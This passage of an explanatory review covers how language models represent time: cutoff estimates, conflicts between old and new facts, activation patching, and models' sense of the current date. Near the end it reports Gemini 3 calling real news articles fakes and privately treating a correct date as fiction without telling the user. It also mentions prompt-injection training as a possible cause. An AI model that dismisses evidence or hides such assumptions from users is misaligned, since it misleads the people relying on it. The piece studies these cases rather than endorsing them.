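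Old pages probably affect the two tests differently. Every old copy of a Wikipedia page makes that version easier for the model to predict. But a page from 2019 is unlikely to contain the words "In 2022 there", while text from 2023 may contain them often, usually followed by "was". So a corpus can include many pages from 2019 without making the model treat 2022 as the future.

OLMo2's training history is consistent with this explanation. Its developers trained it first on a large general web corpus and then on a smaller, more carefully selected one. Between the two stages, the implied year rose from 2021 to 2023 for the 1B model and from 2022 to 2024 for the 7B model. Van Adrichem and colleagues also counted how often each tense followed "In [year] there" in the training data, and by that count the implied year rose from 2020 to 2024. A relatively small amount of newer text can evidently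 shift the implied year, even if most of what the model learned is older.

A recent implied year does not guarantee that a model knows much about recent events. A model could learn to write "In 2022 there was" without learning who won an election that year. Two other tests that relied on factual knowledge did not clearly identify the current year. The implied year also barely changes when a prompt states a different date. The effective cutoff for the tax code is more useful for judging whether a model has learned the latest tax rules, while the implied year is more useful for judging whether the training data could mention a recent event at all.

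### Asking about events in the news

Both tests need the probabilities that a model assigns to words, which many companies do not release. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) instead asked models 1,713 questions about events between 2021 and 2025, such as the date on which the actor Adan Canto died. They chose questions whose answers would have been hard to predict, and told the models to reply "I don't know" when they did not know the answer. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 by comparing it with the correct one. An algorithm then looked for dates after which the average score dropped sharply.

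The researchers also asked each model for its cutoff. The results for five models, all from 2024 or 2025, show how far the dates can differ:

| Model | Developer's date | Date the model gave | Dates when scores dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
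| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable. Grok-4 gave a date about a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave one almost three years earlier than its developer's date. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained GPT-OSS-120B to be very cautious about what it knows. Another possibility is that models repeat dates from older chatbots. In one answer, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave September 2021, the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, although its developer's date was June 2024.

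Developers' dates were closer but often too late. For 22 models, the developer gave a single date and the researchers found at least one drop. The last drop came before the developer's date for 16 of these models, and the median gap across all 22 was three months. The largest gap was 17 months, for Cohere's Command R+.

Some models' scores dropped more than once. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that each drop may mark the end of a different training stage. But at least 13 of the 35 models had a drop in February 2023, and they came from nine companies, which are unlikely to have all ended a training stage in the same month. It seems more likely that the questions became harder at that point, or that the web data many companies use changed.

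### Knowledge from after the stated date

A model may also know about events after its reported cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model's stated cutoff was October 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When the researchers added an instruction giving its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly replied that the two leaders had met in San Francisco on 15 November.

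The organisers did not announce the meeting until 8 November, so the model may have learned about it from later text. Paleka and colleagues caution that the model's answer could also have been a guess, because news reports in October had already discussed a possible visit. Later information can reach a model through the examples of preferred answers that developers collect after the main training data.

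The example also shows a weakness of tests that rely on a model's answers. In the study by Pęzik and colleagues, the same version of GPT-4o declined to answer 99% of questions about events after late October 2023. A model may decline because it lacks the information or because it has learned to avoid questions about events after its stated cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions about events after December 2024, so its very low score for that period doesn't prove that it had learned nothing about those events.

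Instructions that a company adds to its chatbot can also make a model seem more up to date. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that Anthropic's instructions for Claude, which then had a cutoff of November 2024, mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The model could therefore name the new president from those instructions. The only firm limit on what the weights can contain is the date the developer finished training them, which is no later than the model's release.

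### Why recent months are thinly covered

Even when training data run right up to the stated cutoff, they contain less about the final months than data collected later would. People keep writing about an event after it happens, in news stories, reference pages and copies of both. A corpus that ends soon after the event misses most of this text. Models learn facts in proportion to how often those facts appear in the training data, so they are less likely to learn recent ones.

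This is consistent with the six-month gap between Anthropic's two cutoffs for Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4 may be another example. Its training data ran to March 2025, according to an older version of Anthropic's *Models overview*, but the model's scores fell sharply on questions about news from after December 2024. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives June 2026 as both the reliable cutoff and the end of the training data. That would mean the model's coverage stays strong to the end, but none of the three tests described here included it.

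Llama 3.1 8B is one of the few models that all three tests covered:

| Measure | Date |
|---|---|
| Developer's reported cutoff | December 2023 |
| Date the model gave | December 2023 |
| Verb tense, with month | April 2023 |
| Drop in scores on news questions | March 2023 |
| Lowest perplexity on Wikipedia | May 2019 |

The tense test and the news questions both point to spring 2023, eight or nine months before the reported cutoff. The two tests used different versions of the model, and only the version in the news test had been trained to follow instructions. The model's small size may explain part of the gap, since the larger Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same reported cutoff, had its last drop in September 2023.

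An example with invented numbers shows how strongly timing can affect coverage. Suppose the web gains 100 pages about a new football coach in the first month and 20 more in each later month of the job. Coach B has 800 pages after three years in the job, when C takes over. A corpus that ends one month after C's appointment has 100 pages that name C as coach, while one that ends a year after has 320. A model trained on the earlier corpus could have learned about C, but its training data would name B as coach eight times as often.

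## Why does a model give the old answer when it has also learned the new one?

A model can still learn about coach C when its training data name coach B eight times as often. If it answers "B" when asked for the current coach, it may not have learned C's name, or it may have learned it but give "B" a higher probability. Rewording the question can help only in the second case.

### How old text can outweigh new text

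During training, software scores a model on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Take the version of the football example in which the corpus ends in 2024, a year after C's appointment, so that 800 pages name B and 320 name C. Suppose every page contains the words "The team's coach is" followed by one of the two names, and nothing nearby shows when the author wrote them. If the model gives "B" the probability p and "C" the rest, its total loss (the penalty that training reduces) is

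loss(p) = −800 ln p − 320 ln(1 − p).

The loss is lowest where 800/p = 320/(1 − p), which gives p = 800/1,120, or about 71%, the same as the proportion of "B" in the corpus. The model gives "C" the remaining 29%, so software that always picks the more probable name will output "B" every time.

This calculation doesn't favour a name for being newer. Dhingra and colleagues observed that standard language models "have no knowledge of what is 'new' and what is 'old'". A person would understand "Who coaches the team?" as a question about today, but pages from 2021 use the same present tense about B, so the wording does little to distinguish the two periods.

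A temporal cue (words that specify the date) changes which text is relevant. Suppose 100 of the pages mention 2024, and 95 of those name C, while the other five are neglected pages that still name B.

| Question | Pages naming B | Pages naming C | Probability of "B" | Probability of "C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who coaches the team? | 800 | 320 | 71% | 29% |
| As of 2024, who coaches the team? | 5 | 95 | 5% | 95% |

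The same result in the form of odds shows what the cue contributes:

odds of C over B = (320/800) × (95/320)/(5/800) = 0.4 × 47.5 = 19.

The factor of 0.4 reflects the larger volume of text about B. The factor of 47.5 reflects how much more often C's pages mention 2024, and it easily outweighs B's advantage in volume. But a cue can only work this way if the corpus connects the new name with the date. If the corpus had ended a month after C's appointment, hardly any of its pages would have placed C in 2024.

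### Testing for two answers in the same weights

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, call this situation "parametric temporal conflict". A model has a conflict over a fact if it favours the old answer to an undated question q but favours the new answer once the question includes a temporal cue c:

P(old | q) > P(new | q)

P(new | q, c) ≫ P(old | q, c)

They looked for such conflicts in 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024, taken from Wikidata. The offices were head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach. Each outgoing holder had served for at least 180 days, long enough for people to write about them, and the successor's term began within 60 days of the handover. These checks were automatic, and nobody had yet verified a sample by hand.

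One record covers the French presidency, which passed from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande in 2012. The undated question is "Who is the head of state of France?" The dated version begins "As of", gives a time when Hollande was in office, and asks who the head of state was. The researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the two names, rather than asking for a written answer. They averaged the log probability over each name's tokens so that long names were not at a disadvantage.

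A model that had never learned the new name might still rank it first by luck. The researchers therefore kept a record only if the new name scored well enough after the dated question. For a name of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, the requirement was

(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | the dated question and earlier tokens) ≥ −3,

which means an average probability of about 5% per token. They treated the records that failed as facts the model did not know.

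This filter is fairly lenient because the later parts of a name are often easy to predict from the first. A three-token name passes even if its first token has a probability of only 0.1%, provided the other two have 90% each. A name that passes is a plausible answer for the model, but the model might never give it unprompted. The researchers also tried stricter and looser thresholds, and although the rates changed, Llama 3.1 8B always had the highest.

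### How much comes from preference?

The tests used four base models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion weights. The third row of the table follows from the published totals.

| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old name ahead without a date (all records) | 53.0% | 54.4% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Adding a date put the new name ahead (all records) | 2.4% | 3.6% | 6.0% | 7.3% |
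| Adding a date put the old name ahead (all records) | 1.9% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Passed the filter (all records) | 28.2% | 39.8% | 64.6% | 66.1% |
| Conflict (records that passed) | 4.1% | 7.1% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

The first row does not mean that these models are out of date about half the time. A model that knew neither name would rank the old one first about half the time by chance, and many of the offices are obscure, with more than one place called Fântânele in the benchmark. In other records, such as the one that pairs Sarkozy with Hollande as president of France, both names are out of date. Emmanuel Macron has held that office since 2017, so the order in which a model ranks the other two reveals little about whom it would name today.

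Conflict accounts for a small part of the cases in which the old name came first. For Llama, the old name came first in about 4,720 records, and 596 of these (13%) were conflicts that passed the filter. The share was 10% for Mistral, 5% for the larger Qwen model and 2% for the smaller one.

Missing knowledge cannot explain all the other cases for Llama and Mistral. The filter removed about 2,965 of Llama's records. Even if the old name was ahead in all of them, they would account for at most 63% of the old-name cases. In at least another 24%, the new name passed the filter but stayed behind the old one even when the question included a date. Mistral's figures are almost the same. In these cases, the model may have learned the new name only weakly, or it may give the old name too large a lead for a date to reverse. For the two Qwen models, the filter removed so many records that missing knowledge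 could explain nearly all the other cases.

The third row is another reason for caution. For the smallest model, adding a date put the wrong name ahead almost as often as the right one, so some of its apparent conflicts are probably near-ties that any change of wording could have reversed. The effect is clearer in the larger models, with more than twice as many changes toward the right name as toward the wrong one.

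### What a date in the question changes

To get the new name in the conflict cases, Hossain and colleagues next tried putting a date in front of the undated question ("In 2014: Who is the head of state of France?"). They also tried asking for "the current, most up-to-date fact" without giving a date.

| New name ahead in conflict cases | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
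| Number of cases | 101 | 248 | 481 | 596 |
| With a date in front | 61% | 78% | 79% | 81% |
| With a request for the current fact | 42% | 28% | 15% | 19% |

A record counted as a conflict only if one dated question had already put the new name ahead, so the 61–81% figures measure how often a second wording has the same effect. They do not show that a date corrects 61–81% of all outdated answers. The original dated question also changed "is" to "was", but the second wording kept "is", so the change of tense can't explain most of the recoveries.

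Asking for the current fact worked much less well, especially in the two models with the most conflicts. In the football example, the word "current" is a less specific clue than a year and would not help much either, because writers also called B "current" while B had the job.

Getting a model to rank the new name above the old one is also easier than getting it to write the new name. When the models continued the text freely, they named the new office-holder in only 1–15% of conflict cases with a date in front. Base models often continued with something that wasn't a name, such as "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." Models trained to follow instructions would probably answer more directly, but the study left them out because that training could affect which name ranks first.

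Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied how the year in a prompt changes a model's answer. They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion weights, including Llama 3.1 8B, on prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The correct answer is Real Madrid for 2010, and Juventus if the year is changed to 2020. They kept only facts for which a model gave correct and different answers for at least two years.

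A language model processes text through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a hidden state for every token, which is a long list of numbers, and a mechanism called attention lets the calculation for one token draw on earlier tokens. Niwa and colleagues blocked attention to the year from different parts of the prompt and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. They found two paths:

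- **Through the subject.** In the early and middle layers, information about the year enters the hidden states for "Cristiano Ronaldo". When the researchers copied the state of the name's last token from the 2010 prompt into the 2020 prompt, Real Madrid became more likely and Juventus less likely, while other clubs barely changed.
- **Directly to the end.** From the middle layers onwards, the last token of the prompt draws on the year itself. Later layers convert this signal into a preference for one club.

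For most questions, the model used both paths, and together these carried 69–90% of the year's effect. The path through the subject contributed 64–75% of the two paths' combined effect for political and other positions, but 20–46% for sports teams. An undated question has no year for either path to carry. The experiment always put the year first. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so in "Who did Ronaldo play for in 2010?", the year comes too late to change the hidden states for "Ronaldo".

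### Changing the answer from inside the model

Copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another is called activation patching. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, used it on models trained with invented biographies that contradicted one another. Hossain and colleagues applied it to real changes of office-holder, in these steps:

1. Run the model on the dated question and save the hidden state of the last token at one layer.
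2. Run it on the undated question, but replace the hidden state at the same place with the saved one.
3. Check whether the new name is now ahead.
4. Repeat for every layer.

At the most effective layer, the patch put the new name ahead in 72% of conflict cases for the smallest model and in 82–85% for the other three. It had almost no effect in roughly the first 60% of the layers. Niwa and colleagues also found that the preference for one answer forms late.

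The result doesn't precisely locate the preference within the model. In Llama, patching was most effective at the last layer, where the hidden state almost determines the next token, so a patch there largely copies the dated run's answer into the undated run. This confirms that the same weights rank the answers differently when the question has a date, but the model may have selected the name in an earlier layer.

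A second experiment tested whether one general adjustment could replace the date. At a chosen layer, the researchers subtracted the hidden state for each undated question from the one for its dated version, and averaged the differences over conflict cases for the same kind of office. They then added this average, Δ, to the hidden state h of an undated question:

h′ = h + αΔ,

where α sets the strength of the adjustment. Because Δ is an average, it contains no information about the particular office in the question. Almost any large disturbance might change an answer, so they repeated the test with a random direction of the same size.

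| New name ahead in conflict cases | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After adding Δ | 52% | 62% | 29% | 38% |
| After adding a random direction | 26% | 18% | 24% | 31% |
| After adding Δ at an early layer | 45% | 45% | 41% | 46% |

For the Qwen models, Δ worked two to three and a half times as often as the random direction. Its advantage was only five percentage points for Mistral and seven for Llama, which had most of the conflict cases. The comparison also used cases that had helped define Δ. When the researchers defined Δ on one group of offices and tested it on others, it put the new name ahead in 32–54% of conflict cases. It also changed the ranking in 15–21% of cases without a conflict, where it should have had no effect.

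The random direction, which had no connection to dates, still put the new name ahead in 18–31% of cases, which suggests that the two names were often close to begin with. Δ also worked at an early layer where patching had almost no effect, so the experiment does not tie the preference to one part of the model. The authors present steering only as a research tool, since adding a date worked better in all four models. They also needed the answer key to know which questions to adjust, because their attempt to detect conflicts automatically largely failed.

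### Does frequency explain the preference?

Hossain and colleagues suggest that older facts have an advantage because they appear more often in training data, as in the football example. They tested this only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families. They did not count how often the training data named each office-holder, nor did they track the preference during training.

There is good evidence that frequency affects what a model learns. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared six checkpoints, or saved stages of training, of the open model OLMo. The more often a fact appeared in the training data, the more likely the model was to recall it, and this pattern emerged early. But the study compared different facts, so it doesn't test whether a model gives the more frequent of two answers to the same question.

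Other counts show that training data can be weighted towards older material. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted phrases of the form "In [year]" in samples of OLMo2's training data. The most common year was 2008 in the first training stage and 2010 in the second, although the data ran to 2023. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) found that the titles of older medical reviews generally appeared more often in OLMo's training data than those of newer ones. Neither study linked its counts to whether a model gives the old answer or the new one.

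*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) addresses more directly which answer a model prefers. The researchers tested Llama 2, whose training data ended in September 2022, on questions whose answers had changed at least four times since 2000. Its answers best matched those for 2019. They then trained the 70-billion-weight version further on 5,000 questions that it could already sometimes answer correctly, using the answers for one year. On test questions from different Wikipedia pages, with no date in the prompt, its score against the 2022 answers showed a relative increase of up to 62%.

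The extra training did not supply the answers to the test questions, so at least some of the newer facts must already have been in the weights. This is the best evidence here that the problem also affects a much larger model than those Hossain and colleagues tested. Zhao and colleagues only speculated about the cause, suggesting that recent years were less common in the training data.

The order of the training data can matter as much as how often each fact appears in it. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) trained small models on records of 25,000 invented people. Each person appeared 1,000 times in records for the years 2000 to 2024, and some details, such as the person's employer, changed over the years. One version of the corpus presented each person's records in date order and another shuffled them. The two versions contained the same records, so each employer appeared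 equally often in both.

The models trained in date order did best on the latest facts and poorly on earlier years, while those trained on shuffled records did well on every year, as long as the question stated the year. Zhao and Zhu attribute the difference to how much the year helps a model predict the next record. In date order, neighbouring records about a person usually give the same employer, so the year adds almost no information. In shuffled order, records with different employers appear close together, and the model has to use the year to tell them apart.

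Ordinary training data mix text from many years, which is closer to the shuffled version. That would produce the behaviour Hossain and colleagues describe, in which a model holds several answers and needs a date to select the right one. Because order matters, counting old and new mentions can't fully predict which answer a model will give. Zhao and Zhu trained an existing model, Gemma 2 9B, on additional records, shuffling the older ones and putting the recent ones in date order. Its accuracy on undated questions about current facts rose from 42% to 98%, although some of that gain may have come from seeing the recent facts again.

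A direct test of the frequency explanation would count how often each office-holder's name appears in the training data, then check whether the ratio predicts which name a model favours. This test is possible with OLMo, whose training data are public, but none of these studies ran it.

### Which models and facts the evidence covers

The conflict rate rose from 4% in the smallest model to 10% in Llama 3.1 8B. A model can have a conflict only over facts it has learned, so a larger model could have more conflicts simply because it knows more. But the four models also differ in training data and cutoff, and only the two Qwen models allow a reasonably fair comparison of size. The trend may not continue in today's leading models, which are far larger and have had extensive further training. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) found that 30 models of up to 70 billion weights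 did better on quiz questions about older periods, but those questions were not about facts that had changed.

The models rarely had conflicts over the same facts. Before filtering, 1,287 records showed a conflict in at least one model, but only six showed one in all four. Mistral and Llama shared 193 conflicts, while the two Qwen models shared only 38. Hossain and colleagues take this as a sign that similar cutoffs matter more than a common design. However, the Qwen models had fewer conflicts overall, and each pair overlapped about five times as much as chance would predict, so the figures don't favour either explanation.

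Conflicts were most common for heads of state and chief executives, which together make up only 4.5% of the benchmark. In Llama, 23.5% of the head-of-state records showed a conflict before filtering, about three times the rate for head coaches, chairpersons or heads of government. National leaders are among the most written-about office-holders, so a model is more likely to have learned both the old name and the new one. A benchmark made up of well-known leaders would therefore have produced much higher overall rates. All five kinds of office have one holder at a time and a clear date of change. The benchmark contains no prices, laws or software versions, for which an old answer may remain partly correct after a new one appears.

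## Does a model know what the date is?

Adding a date to the question "Who coaches the team?" can change which coach a model names, but people rarely include one when they mean the current coach. A language model has no clock, and its weights don't change after release, so any information about the date must come from the context or from patterns in the training text.

### Why the end of the training data looks like the present

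Text from 2023 describes 2022 in the past tense, 2023 in the present and 2024 in the future. If a corpus ends in 2023, hardly any of its pages describe 2024 in the past tense. A model trained on it therefore learns to continue text as if the present were 2023 or earlier.

A true statement can become false when it is repeated later without its date. A newspaper from September 2023 has its date printed at the top, so a later reader knows that the sentence "Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics" refers to that time. A model's answer usually has no such date. If the model outputs the same sentence in December 2026, the user will read it as a claim about December 2026.

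In the earlier notation, the user wants a(f, today), but the model in effect gives a(f, d), where d is a date that its training makes likely. The model's answer is false if the correct answer changed between d and today. Telling the model today's date corrects d but doesn't add the new answer to its weights.

In chat apps, companies usually give the model the date through a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. Anthropic's *System Prompts* includes an example, the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7. It tells the model to answer as a well-informed person from January 2026 would when talking to someone from the current date, and to say that its answers about current office-holders may be out of date.

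Programmers who connect to Claude directly don't get these prompts, so they must supply the date themselves. *Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling* (tanaikech, 2025) reports the same for Google's Gemini. Through the programming interface, Gemini replied that it had no built-in clock and could not know the date. After tanaikech added the date to the instructions, it used the correct date.

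### A declared year and an implied year

Van Adrichem and colleagues used two measures of the year a model treats as the present when nobody supplies the date. The implied year is the one at which the model switches from "was" to "is" or "will", the test used earlier to estimate training cutoffs. The declared year is the one the model gives when asked, averaged over ten prompts such as "Today, the year is" for base models and "As of today, what is the year?" for models trained to follow instructions.

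OLMo2's developers released versions from several points in its training, so the researchers could see when each year took shape. After the two pretraining stages came supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example requests paired with suitable replies. The table gives the declared year and its standard deviation across the prompts:

| After | OLMo2 1B | OLMo2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| First pretraining stage | 2015 ± 2.3 | 2016 ± 3.7 |
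| Second pretraining stage | 2011 ± 15.0 | 2016 ± 3.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2023 ± 0.0 | 2023 ± 0.0 |

By the end of pretraining, the implied year had reached 2023 for the smaller model and 2024 for the larger one, and it stayed close to that afterwards. Their declared years still averaged 2011 and 2016, with a probability of only about 6%. Fine-tuning raised that probability to 60% for the smaller model and 53% for the larger.

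The researchers then fine-tuned the 1B model again on altered data. When they removed every example containing a number of 1,000 or more, the model declared 2021 each time, with a probability of 19%. Learning to follow instructions was therefore enough to make its answers consistent, but not to move them to 2023. In eight other versions, the researchers shifted every four-digit number by a fixed amount, such as up by 200 or down by 35. The declared year shifted by the same amount in seven versions and was one year off in the eighth.

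### Different mechanisms inside the model

To find what controls the implied year, van Adrichem and colleagues searched the hidden states of OLMo2 7B for a single quantity that determines the verb's tense. They ran the model on two prompts with different years and copied only this quantity from one run into the other. If it represents the year, the verb's tense should change to match the copied year.

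The swap worked at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22. Copying a randomly chosen quantity gave the expected tense only 14% of the time, which is how often the two years needed the same tense anyway. In the early layers, the swap also worked with numbers from sums, such as the 1789 in "999 - 1 + 1789". Apparently, the early layers treat any number that looks like a year as one, and only later layers account for how the text uses it.

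The researchers found no comparable mechanism for the year the model says it is. They switched off parts of the model, one token and five layers at a time, and measured how the probability of its answer changed. The parts that mattered differed among four wordings of the question. The first token often had the largest effect, even when it had nothing to do with time. The same method gave a consistent result for verb tense, where the year mattered in the early layers and the last token mattered in the later ones. The search covered only one model, so it can't rule out that other models have a mechanism shared across wordings.

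### Attempts to change the year

If the two years depend on different parts of a model, changing one may leave the other as it was. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on versions of OLMo2 1B with three methods. The first was a system prompt that read "The current year is", followed by a target year. They tried all 351 years from 1900 to 2250, both on an ordinary fine-tuned model and on one whose fine-tuning examples had included a prompt of this kind. The second was the fine-tuning on shifted years, and the third was weight editing, which directly changes a small part of a model's weights. The table shows how often each year matched the target exactly:

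| Method | Declared year | Implied year |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, ordinary model | 50.7% of 351 | 1.4% of 351 |
| System prompt, model trained with such prompts | 94.6% of 351 | 1.7% of 351 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Weight edit aimed at the declared year | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Weight edit aimed at the implied year | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

When the system prompt gave the year as 1988, the specially trained model also gave it as 1988 but used the past tense for years up to 2021. The year implied by its verb tenses stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the target, so the few matches were for target years close to what its tenses already implied.

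Fine-tuning on shifted years had some effect only when the target was later than 2023. With targets of 2029, 2041 and 2058, the implied year moved to 2029, 2040 and 2050, but with a target of 2223 it was 2022. For all four targets before 2023, it was 2020. The weight edits were more precise, but each changed only the implied year or only the declared year. The edit for the implied year came within six years of every target and left the declared year at 2022 or 2023.

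The system prompt sometimes worked better on other models. Qwen3.5 27B declared the target year every time, and its implied year matched in 53.3% of cases. Qwen3.5 9B also declared the target year every time, but its implied year matched in only 1.1% of cases. Gemma 3 4B's implied year matched more often than its declared year (39.9% versus 23.1%). Results varied between models and did not consistently improve with size, so the near-total failure in OLMo2 1B may not be typical of today's leading models, which are far larger.

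### What verb tense can't show about facts

These experiments measured which verb follows a year, not whether the model's facts changed. A model that is told it is 2026 but has an implied year of 2023 might write about a 2025 election as if it hadn't happened yet, which is a different error from naming the wrong winner.

In another test from the same study, Van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo2 models for the most recent instance of 18 recurring things, such as Winter Olympics hosts and British prime ministers. They counted an answer as current if it was right for about 2023, when the training data ended. The base models gave a current answer to only 4% of the prompts, a real but older answer to 81%, and an invalid answer to 15%. The fine-tuned models declined to answer 54% of the prompts, gave a current answer to 25%, and gave an invalid answer to 5%.

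The base models' verb tense implied that the present was 2023 or 2024, but most of the names they gave were from earlier years. So the end of the training data is only a rough guide to the date a model's output implies. For facts, the implied date may be years earlier, as the earlier evidence on old and new text would suggest.

### Models that disputed the date

The best-known case of a model rejecting the date comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who tried Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025. He tried it a day before its release, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ran only through 2024.

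*Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reprints Karpathy's account. When he said it was 2025, the model "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". He showed it news articles, Wikipedia entries and image search results. It replied that they were all fake and pointed to small details as signs that AI had generated them. Karpathy then noticed that the search tool was off. With the tool on, the model searched the web and accepted the date.

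This is an extreme example of an answer that is consistent and wrong. If the year were 2024, an article dated 2025 would have to be fake, so the model dismissed each new piece of evidence as another forgery. The weights may not have been the only cause, because Karpathy suspected that the test version had an out-of-date system prompt, which might have given the model the wrong date.

That explanation doesn't cover a second account in the same post. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, used Gemini 3 to edit an issue, with a system prompt that correctly gave the date as 18 November 2025. The summary of the model's reasoning that Google displays showed that the model treated that date as the future and the newsletter as fiction. The model didn't mention this when it returned the edits, so Blair could see the problem only from the summary.

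A model can even mistake a date within its training period for a future one. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a September 2025 post by the developer Simon Willison about Google's Nano Banana. When asked for key events from December 2024, the model replied that the date was in the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025.

The problem continued into 2026. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes how Gemini 3.0 Pro behaved with web search on and the date given as 12 February 2026. When a user asked who leads the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had described the news reports it found as possible satire or an alternate reality. When the question was about the year's most surprising events, its reasoning included the possibility that the user wanted a forecast written as news. According to the post, the model nearly always reached a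 reasonable answer, but only after a lot of extra processing.

These accounts come from people who noticed something odd, so they don't show how often it happens or why. Blair suggests Gemini's training included so many tests that it came to treat ordinary requests as tests too. A commenter on the February post wonders whether the cause is training against prompt injection, in which someone hides misleading instructions in a document. Nobody in either discussion tested these explanations.

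Willison (2026) quotes a notice in the system prompt for Claude Opus 5, which states that Anthropic suspended access to two models in June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. Since these events happened after the model's training data ended, the notice instructs the model to confirm them if asked and not to deny them. A notice like this can cover a few events that a company expects users to ask about, but not everything that has happened since the cutoff.

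### Asking a model to answer from the past

Researchers have also run the opposite test, telling a model to answer as if its knowledge ended on an earlier date. Here the model has usually learned both answers, so a failure can't be blamed on missing information. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), researchers tried this with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B on three kinds of question:

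| Kind of question | Example | Answer the instruction should produce | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fact | Who is the US president? (2022) | Joe Biden, not Donald Trump | 82.5% |
| Meaning of a word | What does "TikTok" mean? (about 2010) | The sound of a clock, not the app | 70.0% |
| Consequence of a later event | In which year are the Tokyo Olympics? (2018) | 2020, not 2021 | 19.2% |

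The first result shows that an instruction about the date can change a model's factual answers, at least in large models that already have the older fact in their weights. The verb-tense experiments didn't show this. None of these studies gave a model a different date and then measured both its factual answers and its verb tense, so they don't show whether the two change together.

The Tokyo question is harder because the instruction rules out the cause, the COVID-19 pandemic, while the question is only about its effect. To answer correctly, the model must infer that someone in 2018 would have expected the Games to take place on schedule. Models trained to reason at length did much better on such questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71% and OpenAI's o3 on about 51%.

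Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve these results by adding a short step before the answer. In one version, the model first restates its assumed cutoff in a sentence. In another, it also recalls a relevant fact and its year. They compared these with the common instruction to think step by step. The table shows how often the models chose the right answer to questions about consequences:

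| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier date only | 39.0% | 50.5% | 61.6% |
| Plus "think step by step" | 32.6% | 25.1% | 61.2% |
| Plus restating the date | 53.2% | 64.6% | 68.4% |
| Plus restating the date, then recalling facts | 58.6% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

These figures are not comparable with the earlier 19.2%, because Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model could answer correctly without the instruction. The team suggests that step-by-step reasoning hurts performance by bringing up later facts that influence the answer. That may be true of GPT-4o, whose score halved, but gpt-oss-120b's score hardly changed, and the reasoning models in the earlier study did best.

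In a further test, Llama 3.3 70B had to say whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with an assumed cutoff between zero and nine years before the event. The right answer was always "No". Given only the date, the model answered correctly 72% of the time on average. Thinking step by step raised this to 82%, and restating the date and recalling facts raised it to about 90%. But the test included no events from before the assumed cutoff, so a model that said "No" more readily would also have scored higher.

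Even a model that follows the instruction may still use later knowledge. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models yes-or-no forecasting questions and told them to use only information from before 2023. They scored each forecast with

Brier score = (p − y)²,

where p is the probability that the model gave to "yes", and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. About 200 of the questions had known outcomes before any of the models' cutoffs, and about 275 were settled only after all of them. If the models had ignored what they learned after 2022, they should have done about equally well on both groups.

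The instruction removed only 48% of the difference between the groups. It removed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics, perhaps because elections and wars receive so much coverage. The later questions might have been harder, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. The two models did about equally well on questions that neither could have seen.

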